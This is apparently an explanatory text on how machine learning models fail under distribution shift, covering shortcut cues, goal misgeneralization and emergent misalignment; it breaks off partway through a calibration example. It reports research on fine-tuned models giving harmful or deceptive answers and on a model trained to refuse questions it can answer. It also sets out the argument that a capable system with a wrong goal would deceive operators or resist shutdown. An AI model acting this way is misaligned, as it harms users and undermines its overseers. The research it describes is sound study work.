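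Performance does not always fall much on data newer than the training data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a fake-news classifier on later articles and, separately, on articles about new topics. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranked the articles, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9964 on later articles and to 0.9475 on new topics. The study treats average precision as unaffected by label shift, a change in the proportions of real and fake articles, but it tends to fall when the class of interest becomes rarer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake articles, is a safer guide because it does not depend on those proportions. It fell from 99.1% to 94.8% on new topics. The classifier's F1 score, which does depend on them, fell sharply. Most of that drop came from label shift and a badly placed cut-off, which developers could correct if they had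 labelled articles on the new topics.

### Accuracy on the line

In theory, two models with the same accuracy on familiar data could do very differently on new data. Miller and colleagues tested over 3,000 models and found that they usually don't. The models ranged from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. When the researchers plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

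*Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b*

Φ⁻¹, which certified defences also use, converts a probability to standard deviations on the bell curve. The line explained 98.4% of the variation between models on the satellite images and 99.5% on one of the re-collected CIFAR-10 sets. Models moved along the line, not off it, when they were trained for longer, on more of the same data or with different settings.

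This makes a raw accuracy on new data hard to interpret. A model may do better on it only because it is better in general. To separate the two, researchers use effective robustness:

*effective robustness = actual accuracy on new data − accuracy the line predicts*

The result of this calculation depends on the scale, as three of the models that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 show. The researchers fitted a straight line to the percentages, *new = 1.69 × original − 72.7*. The last column instead subtracts 0.45 on the bell-curve scale, the average gap for seven of their models.

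| Model | Original test set | New test set | Predicted from percentages | Predicted on bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| PyramidNet, the best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 95.5% |

On a percentage scale, the best model has an effective robustness of 1.9 points. On the bell-curve scale it has none, because its accuracy on the new images matches the prediction from its accuracy on the old ones.

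Some papers instead divide accuracy on new data by accuracy on familiar data. By this measure, the best model keeps 97% of its accuracy and the random-features model only 85%, although both lie on the same line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which uses the ratio, notes that the two definitions rank models the same way when the models are about equally accurate on familiar data, but can rank them differently otherwise.

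### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions. On the tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at the new one. Since guessing would give 50%, a hospital could not tell from the usual test whether a model would work well there or do no better than chance. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases on the same tissue data, and on four of five other datasets, where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data.

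More recent work suggests that average accuracy hides many of these reversals. Suppose a weak model gets 700 of 1,000 new images right and a strong one gets 800. The strong model could still do worse on most of the images, getting 100 fewer right among 600 of them, if it gets 200 more right among the other 400.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such subsets. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which new examples each one got right. They then used a program to search for a set of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy. The table shows the largest subset where the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.3 or lower.

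| New data | Examples | Share in the reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 75% |
| Online comments, by demographic group | 52,823 | 50% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 146,722 | 40% |
| Everyday photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera trap | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 6% |

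Because a search for reversals might find them by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models not used in the search. On the X-rays, the reversal also appeared when these models had different designs from those used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets showed the usual positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the reversed subsets were not just hard or mislabelled cases.

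It is less clear what the subsets have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain kind of condition around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set, a difference too small to explain much. The likely cause is that better models rely more on cues that work only in the training data, but the experiment did not identify those cues.

Incorrect training labels can also reverse the correlation, so that models with higher accuracy on data like the training data have lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, explains that a model has to use irrelevant features to fit wrong labels, and these then cause errors on new data. With coloured images of handwritten digits, the correlation was positive when few training labels were wrong and negative when many were. It stayed positive if training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong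 labels. Collecting more data of the same quality did not help and could make the problem worse.

### Language models

The data that language models learn from are so broad that it is often unclear what counts as new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the training distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources:

*P[training] = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α[M]P[M]*

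A broader mixture of training data makes it more likely that some source resembles the user's task. But the task's rules, the style of the prompt or the available tools can still differ from anything in the mixture. A similar problem arises when automated judges score the output of newer models.

One way to measure the effect is to alter questions that a model can already answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports these results, among others:

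| Task | Alteration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives something in a sentence | Rephrased template | 98% | 71% |
| Working out who receives something in a sentence | Another language | 98% | 83% |
| Questions about prices | Typing errors | 96% | 80% |
| MMLU | Irrelevant text added | 65% | 55% |
| MMLU | Different symbols for the options | 65% | 60% |

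A model that scores 65% on MMLU is far weaker than current ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy a leading model would lose today. Some of the alterations, such as adding irrelevant text, can also make a question harder for anyone, whereas changing the symbol for an option should make no difference. The best comparison for more recent models is the test by Rabanser and colleagues, in which some agents from 2026 still lost a good deal of accuracy when tasks were reworded.

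### Broader data and altered copies

The most obvious remedy is to train on more varied data, so that fewer inputs are new. *nnFoundation* (2026) compared pretrained radiology models with versions trained from scratch, in seven pairs of familiar and new settings. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the region a model marks on a scan overlaps with the correct region.

| Model | Familiar data | New data | Drop |
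|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, pretrained | 0.849 | 0.749 | 0.100 |
| Convolutional network, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.120 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.822 | 0.727 | 0.095 |
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.655 | 0.512 | 0.143 |

Pretraining raised scores in all seven settings and made the drop somewhat smaller. With so few settings, the margins of error are wide, and some of the benefit may be movement along the line. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet left models on the same line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but put them on a different one for the wildlife photographs.

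Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images with changed colours or added blur. For example, hospitals stain tissue differently, so a developer might vary the colours in the tissue images. In Miller and colleagues' tests on the tissue data, strong augmentation greatly reduced but did not remove the differences between models at the new hospital. As with adversarial training, the developer has to guess which changes will matter.

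### Features common to several sources

If the developer has data from several sources, such as four hospitals, the model can learn to use only the features those sources share. One method that follows from the Ben-David bound trains two networks. The first turns each input into a set of features, and the second predicts from those features which source the input came from. Training rewards the first network for accurate predictions on the main task and for making the second network fail. When the second network does no better than chance, the features look the same across sources, and the distance term in the bound is small.

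However, matching the feature distributions can raise λ. Suppose 60% of essays deserve to pass in one district and 30% in another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any program that uses them must pass the same share of essays in both. Whatever that share is, the program's error rates in the two districts add up to at least 30%. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that methods of this type change λ without controlling it, and that the usual argument for them is imprecise.

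### Averaging weights and adapting during use

Developers can also fine-tune one pretrained model several times, with different settings, and average the weights:

*θ[average] = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ[k]) ÷ k*

Averaging the weights of models from several training runs produces a single model that, unlike an ensemble, takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Averaging tends to cancel the quirks of individual runs, which can help on new data. The runs have to start from the same pretrained model, because networks trained separately from scratch store similar features in different places, and averaging their weights usually produces a model that performs poorly. Averaging will not remove a misleading cue that every run learned.

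Other methods adapt the model while it is in use. A simple version recalculates the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals, so that darker photographs from a new clinic, for example, no longer produce unusual values in the later layers. More ambitious versions adjust the weights to make the model's answers more confident. This can improve the answers if they were mostly right, but it makes the model more confident in its mistakes if they were mostly wrong. Neither approach uses correct answers from the new setting, so the impossibility results apply to both.

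A few labels from the new setting change the situation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed training that minimises a blend of two errors:

*α × error on T + (1 − α) × error on S*

With α = 1, the developer uses only the new examples, which are relevant but few, and with α = 0, only the old ones. In the paper's experiments on classifying opinions in text, values in between did better than either extreme. The best α depends on how different the settings are and how many examples the developer has from each.

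### Do specialized methods beat ordinary training?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it performs well on a new one. By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods but tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing between trained models. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialized methods on every dataset.

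The rule for choosing a model matters because every method has settings to tune. A researcher who picks the settings that do best on the new source has used its labels, which a real developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete if it has no rule for choosing a model.

Later comparisons have mostly had the same result. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite several, including one on WILDS, in which no specialized method consistently beat ordinary training. Scores on the benchmarks have since risen a lot, but the newer methods also start from models pretrained on web-scale data. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that this makes it unclear whether the methods themselves have improved.

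Existing benchmarks may understate the value of specialized methods. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these benchmarks cannot show the benefit of ignoring unreliable cues. If a cue still works on the new data, a method that ignores it only loses accuracy. A suitable test needs a shift that makes the cue misleading, and on such a test, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data should not be strongly positively correlated. Most popular benchmarks have this correlation. The argument explains why ordinary training does so well on them, but it does not show that any existing method would do better on a suitable test.

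### Real gains and leaked tests

Test-set leakage occurs when a test's questions or answers influence the training of the model being tested. It can happen when a developer collects training data from the web and the test is among them. Tuning a model repeatedly against the same test is a milder form. Recht and colleagues separate its effect from others by splitting the difference between the old and new test errors into three parts:

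- the adaptivity gap, or how far the old test error is from the true error on the old distribution
- the distribution gap, or the difference between the true errors on the old and new distributions
- the generalization gap, or how far the new test error is from the true error on the new distribution, which is due to chance

Leakage affects the adaptivity gap. One model's results are not enough to separate this gap from the distribution gap. Comparing many models helps, because gains that came only from fitting the old test set would shrink or vanish on the new one. But on CIFAR-10, each percentage point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one.

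Researchers can use the same comparison to check a single model. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line *new = 1.11 × original − 20.2*, so a model with 80% accuracy on the original images should get about 69% on the new ones. If it gets 60%, it may have memorised some of the original images.

Leakage of the new data instead raises accuracy on that data above the line, which looks exactly like effective robustness. This is a particular problem for models trained on web data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on images and text kept a positive correlation even on the reversed subsets, but they do not take this as proof of robustness, since the models may have trained on those public datasets. Pretraining raises a similar doubt about DomainBed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the protocol treats the test source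 as unseen without addressing what the pretrained weights may already contain.

A model can also appear robust without having seen any test images if researchers choose the wrong test set to represent familiar data. ImageNet covers only a small part of the kind of data that models such as CLIP learned from. Their apparent effective robustness shrinks when the comparison uses several test sets that together cover the training data of all the models being compared.

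To check whether a gain is real, a developer can write a second test using the same method after the model's training data were collected, and keep it private. Suppose a new model raises accuracy on a public test of unfamiliar data from 70% to 80%. If accuracy on 1,000 newly written questions rises from 69% to 79%, the gain is probably real. If it rises only from 69% to 71%, which is within the margin of error, a likely explanation is that the public test leaked into the training data. The developer can check whether the new questions are simply harder by running both tests on older models that cannot have seen either. The private test stops working if it leaks, and a developer who repeatedly tunes models against it will eventually need another.

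## Learning a cue that only goes along with the right answer

Suppose that in the district's training data, nearly every essay that deserved to pass was also long. A program that judges the argument and a program that counts the words would both reproduce the teachers' marks. An ordinary test would barely separate them, because its essays come from the same collection as the training essays. The two programs would give different marks only to a short, good essay or a long, empty one.

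Length is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Several rules often fit the training data about equally well, which is also why equally accurate models can disagree about one person. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a real case in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals put in their chest X-rays. A token is strong evidence of which hospital took the X-ray but gives no information about the patient's lungs.

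### Birds and backgrounds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land.

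| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that uses only the background, and predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right. It misclassifies the other 240, where the bird doesn't match the background.

Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report the accuracy of whichever group does worst:

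*worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ size of g)*

This is 0% for the background classifier. The test set has equal numbers of each bird on each background, so the classifier would get half of it right. But researchers usually reweight the average to match the training proportions, which would bring the reported figure back to 95%.

Real networks use both the bird and the background. After long ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network was 97.3% accurate on new images on average, but 60.0% accurate on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It must have partly memorised those images, because it did poorly on new ones of the same kind.

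### Why training settles on the cue

The background alone predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images. Once a network uses it, those images produce little error, and only the remaining 5% push the weights towards the bird itself. A large network can also fit those few images by memorising them.

Networks also tend to pick up such cues early. After a single pass through the training images, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 93.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. This gap can't be attributed to the background alone, because 77% of the training images show landbirds, and a network that tended to answer "landbird" whatever the background would also fail on waterbirds on land. Still, a network can reach a high average accuracy long before it handles the rare cases.

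The clearest evidence that networks favour simple cues comes from an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. In one version, both halves matched the label in every training image, so either was sufficient and neither was more common. The researchers then tested the network on images where the halves disagreed, with the vehicle as the correct answer. Its worst-group accuracy was 0% because it had used the digit, which is much easier to recognise, and ignored the vehicle. When the digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images, the network learned about the vehicle too.

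A network can rely on a cue even when it has also learned the features that should determine the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, but it gave the background too much weight when one was present.

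### Training for the worst group

One remedy changes what training minimises. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss (the measure of error) with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

*minimum over θ of the maximum over groups g of [average of L(f(x), y) in group g]*

Group DRO has the same form as adversarial training, but it minimizes the loss on the worst group of examples rather than the loss under the worst small change to an image. Suppose one rule has a loss of 0.1 on a group containing 95% of images and 2 on a group containing the other 5%, while another rule has a loss of 0.3 on both groups. Ordinary training selects the first rule because its average loss is 0.195, compared with 0.3 for the second. Group DRO selects the second rule, since its worst-group loss is 0.3 and the first rule's is 2.

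The software keeps a weight for each group. After each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, so examples from those groups influence the network more. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

Group DRO can fail if a network memorises all its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, and group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, so the penalty helped only when combined with group DRO.

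Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers added C ÷ √n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a setting they tuned. This raised the Waterbirds figure to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave 91.4%.

Reweighting the groups to count equally is simpler than group DRO and did almost as well on Waterbirds, at 88.0%. In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" are the misleading cue. Reweighting reached 64.8% there, slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

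### Retraining the last layer

If the network already recognises the birds, changing how it uses that information may be enough. The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues replace the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. Since the other layers stay fixed, this takes minutes on one GPU.

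DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds. Across four benchmarks it performed about as well as group DRO, slightly ahead on two and behind on two, although it needs group labels for far fewer images.

Waterbirds results slightly overstate how well DFR works, because DFR gets its mismatched birds from the validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made more balanced than the training set. A developer who splits off a validation set at random would have only a handful of these birds. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined realistic medical data and found that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

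### Guessing the groups

Often nobody has recorded which images contain the misleading cue. Several methods therefore guess, using the fact that a network relying on a shortcut makes mistakes where the shortcut fails. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), a method by Liu and colleagues from 2021, trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples it gets wrong in a set E, and trains a second model to minimise

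*λ × total loss on E + total loss on the other examples*

with λ above 1. The first model must not train for too long, or it will memorise the mismatched birds and E will be empty.

The guesses are rough. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured them on Waterbirds with CLIP features. JTT's error set contained 78.6% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but only 24.1% of the set belonged to that group. JTT therefore flagged roughly 180 images, including 44 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Some of the others may have been landbirds on water, which also deserve extra weight.

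Zhu and colleagues deliberately make the first model worse by removing the part of each image's features that corresponds to the class names. The model then has to rely on what is left, such as the background, so its errors are a clearer sign of which birds are mismatched. The method flagged about 100 images, which included 45 of the 56 mismatched birds.

The table shows Waterbirds results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

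| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% | none |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | validation images, for tuning |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | all training and validation images |
| DFR | 94.2% | 92.9% | validation images, for tuning and retraining |

Every remedy lowers average accuracy by four or five points, as expected, because the background helps on a mix where it indicates the right answer 95% of the time. The gains also depend on the baseline. Ordinary training scores 74.9% here, but Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% from a similar network after tuning it.

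Every method in the table needs some group labels to improve the worst group, so someone still has to know what the misleading cue is. JTT trains without group labels, but its developers used them to choose settings such as λ. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods in this literature use group labels to choose settings.

A good result on Waterbirds may not carry over to another problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

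### Large pretrained models

Models trained on hundreds of millions of images can still be misled by the background, such as grass behind a gull. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds without training them on it. The models picked whichever description fitted the image better. Average accuracy was 74.5% for CLIP and 72.4% for SigLIP 2, while worst-group accuracy was 51.3% and 50.9%, respectively. Because neither model was trained on the skewed Waterbirds data, both must already have had the weakness.

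Zhu and colleagues report that a new last layer trained on the skewed data, on top of a large CLIP model, reached 97.6% accuracy on average but 65.9% on the worst group, while DFR reached 89.7% on the worst group. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) reports that adapting these models in ordinary ways, through prompt tuning or last-layer training, may make them less robust across groups than before.

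Zaazou and Thomas propose a fix that needs no mismatched birds. They paste one cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, run the images through the model, and average the resulting features. The object is the same each time, so the average keeps its contribution, while the backgrounds average out to something that carries no information about the class. They then train the model to produce this average for the object on any background. Worst-group accuracy passed 90% even when every training bird appeared on its matching background, a setting where DFR has nothing to balance. About 50 cut-out objects were nearly enough. However, the developer has to know that backgrounds are the problem.

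Outside the laboratory, developers have no list of misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from mistakes that GPT-4o made on real images and identified 124 cues behind them. The best of 15 models that handle images and text answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Scores were low partly because the questions came from one model's failures, and the models tested are now old. Fine-tuning on varied examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement apparently extended to cues that were not in the fine-tuning data. If that holds up, developers might not need to identify every cue in advance.

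### Losing competence or keeping it

When a classifier follows the wrong cue, it gives a wrong label, but an agent may carry out a long series of sensible actions towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly and may, for instance, walk into walls. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

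A system that stops working and one that competently pursues the wrong goal both get a low reward, so a single robustness score can't be used to distinguish them. Some researchers therefore treat staying capable and still pursuing the intended goal as two separate dimensions of robustness. On this view, more robustness is not always better, since a delivery robot that gets confused in an unfamiliar street and stops may be preferable to one that drives skilfully to the wrong house.

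Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let τ be a record of what an agent saw and did. One can calculate how probable τ would be for a system pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how probable it would be for a system that just reacts by fixed rules to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when

*reward is low and p[agent](τ) > p[device](τ), on average*

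where "device" means the system with fixed rules. They tried this on a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, and a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of about 7%. They had written these paths themselves to represent each case, so the test shows only that the definition works on clear examples. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

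### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in all of them the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent would therefore earn the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go to the right-hand end.

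They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

The score alone would not make this obvious, because it can look like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the way. The small difference could come from the agent being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using a coin the agent could not see, and the agent did only a little better when the coin was visible.

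The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to go right, so the researchers made the wall permeable to find out. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But a second network, trained alongside it to estimate how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those estimates. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training.

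More varied training fixed most of the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Another task, a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, took more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around that corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

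All of this depends on knowing what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to choose the training levels automatically. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Training aims to minimize the largest regret, much as group DRO minimizes the largest group loss. If the search can find levels where the coin is somewhere else, an agent that only runs right will have high regret on them and will train on more of them.

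The same paper checks whether a failure was competent by scoring the agent on the goal it seems to be pursuing, which was not used in training. If the agent scores high on that goal and low on the real one, that is good evidence that it kept its abilities.

### A language model with a switch

Language models can fail this way too, at least when researchers build them to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) labelled the same school science questions either A or B. They trained a small model to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A.

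Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's score, so the model had not forgotten any science. Accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero because the model now nearly always answered as Alice, who refuses questions with that label.

The paper explains this with a simple model in which training leaves each character as it is and changes only how often it appears. If character i appears with probability w[i] and earns an average reward of r[i], then its score η[i], from which w[i] is computed in the same way as a token's probability, changes at the rate

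*w[i] × (r[i] − average reward)*

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on label A, Bob earns 0, and each appears half the time. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises and Bob's falls by the same amount, until Bob disappears. What either would do with label B does not affect the calculation. Because the researchers created the failure themselves, the experiment does not show how often it arises naturally. But it shows that training can succeed completely and still make a model useless on questions it is able to answer.

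### Broad effects of narrow finetuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this result and found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

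This looks at first like the same mechanism. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "do harm", and training seems to favour the broad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to look for the narrow rule. It found no strong runs that fitted the training data as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere.

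In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour to similar inputs and does not switch the model to a general evil persona. They gave fine-tuned models 822 real user prompts and had another model rate how harmful each answer was. They also used the original model's hidden states to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Answers became less harmful as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They found no consistent pattern of this kind when they instead told four original models to be evil.

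The correlation is somewhat overstated, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. For three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The experiments on format are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply learned to do harm, changing the format should have had less effect.

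*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found something close to a shortcut in models fine-tuned on a mix of the insecure code and harmless data. The models looked well behaved on the standard questions, but they again gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. The coding context worked much like the label in the Alice and Bob experiment. A developer who checked only the standard questions would have thought the harmless data had solved the problem.

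The size of the effect also varies a lot. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made answers less aligned in all four model families it tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured a rise of 23.1 percentage points in deception for GPT-4o, but cites other work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the rapid improvement mostly disappeared.

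Emergent misalignment belongs with shortcut learning because the training data don't determine how far the behaviour should spread. But it is a poor example of goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward, whereas emergently misaligned models learned from bad examples. They also don't clearly pursue one goal. Their behaviour depends on format and context, and narrowly finetuned models often contradict themselves, even about who they are.

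### Why competent failure might be worse

The main argument for treating goal misgeneralization separately is that an agent that stays competent can use everything it knows to bring about a bad result, which can do more harm than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause. Langosco and colleagues add that a highly capable system with the wrong goal, unlike a confused one, would have a reason to deceive its operators or stop them from switching it off, because being switched off would keep it from reaching that goal.

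Better training and larger models should make capability failures rarer, but they could make goal misgeneralization more serious, since a more capable system does more damage when it pursues the same wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization is also harder to spot early, because an agent with the wrong goal can behave correctly in training, as the CoinRun agent did when it behaved exactly like one that had learned to pursue coins.

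I would not apply the ranking too strictly to present systems. Accidents caused by incompetence can kill people, and a program that misreads X-rays because of a metal token does harm without pursuing any goal. The argument is strongest for systems that can plan around obstacles, including people, and CoinRun agents are far from being able to do that.

### What the word "goal" adds

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still object to the word "goal". The Waterbirds classifier uses the background, and nobody thinks it helps to say that its goal is to sort backgrounds. Likewise, saying that the CoinRun agent "wants" to reach the right-hand end may be only a more dramatic way of saying that it moves right. Almost any behaviour also counts as the perfect pursuit of some goal if the goal can be chosen afterwards. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a corner because it plans badly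 could be described as having the goal of staying there.

The best reply is that a goal is worth talking about when it predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents that they had trained to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, usually ones it had never been trained to seek, and recorded which it reached first. If the agent has stable preferences, each object should have a score s such that

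*chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(s[B] − s[A]))*

Only 24 scores had to account for 276 pairs of objects, so they could easily have failed to fit. Scores fitted on three-quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about unfamiliar objects. Preferences from early in training also persisted after the agents trained on a new target.

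This is decent evidence that "goal" can be a useful summary, but the sceptic can still reply that a system that detects colours and shapes, and heads for whichever it detects most strongly, would also choose consistently. The scores predict which object an agent will approach, but they don't show that it would find another way there if someone blocked its path, and that flexibility is what makes a wrong goal dangerous.

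Developers can't predict which preferences an agent will learn just from knowing that agents have stable ones. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, but in Brown and Young's mazes shape usually mattered more.

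## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

An error does less harm if the system signals that it may be wrong. System C makes 100 mistakes, 55 of them on the 100 essays from unfamiliar schools. If it reported low confidence on those essays, a teacher could re-mark only those and correct more than half of the mistakes. If it were equally confident about all 1,000 essays, she would have to re-mark about 550 to find as many.

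### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, testers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

*ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|*

Suppose an essay marker reports 90% confidence on 600 essays and gets 80% of them right. It reports 60% confidence on another 400 and gets 65% right. Then

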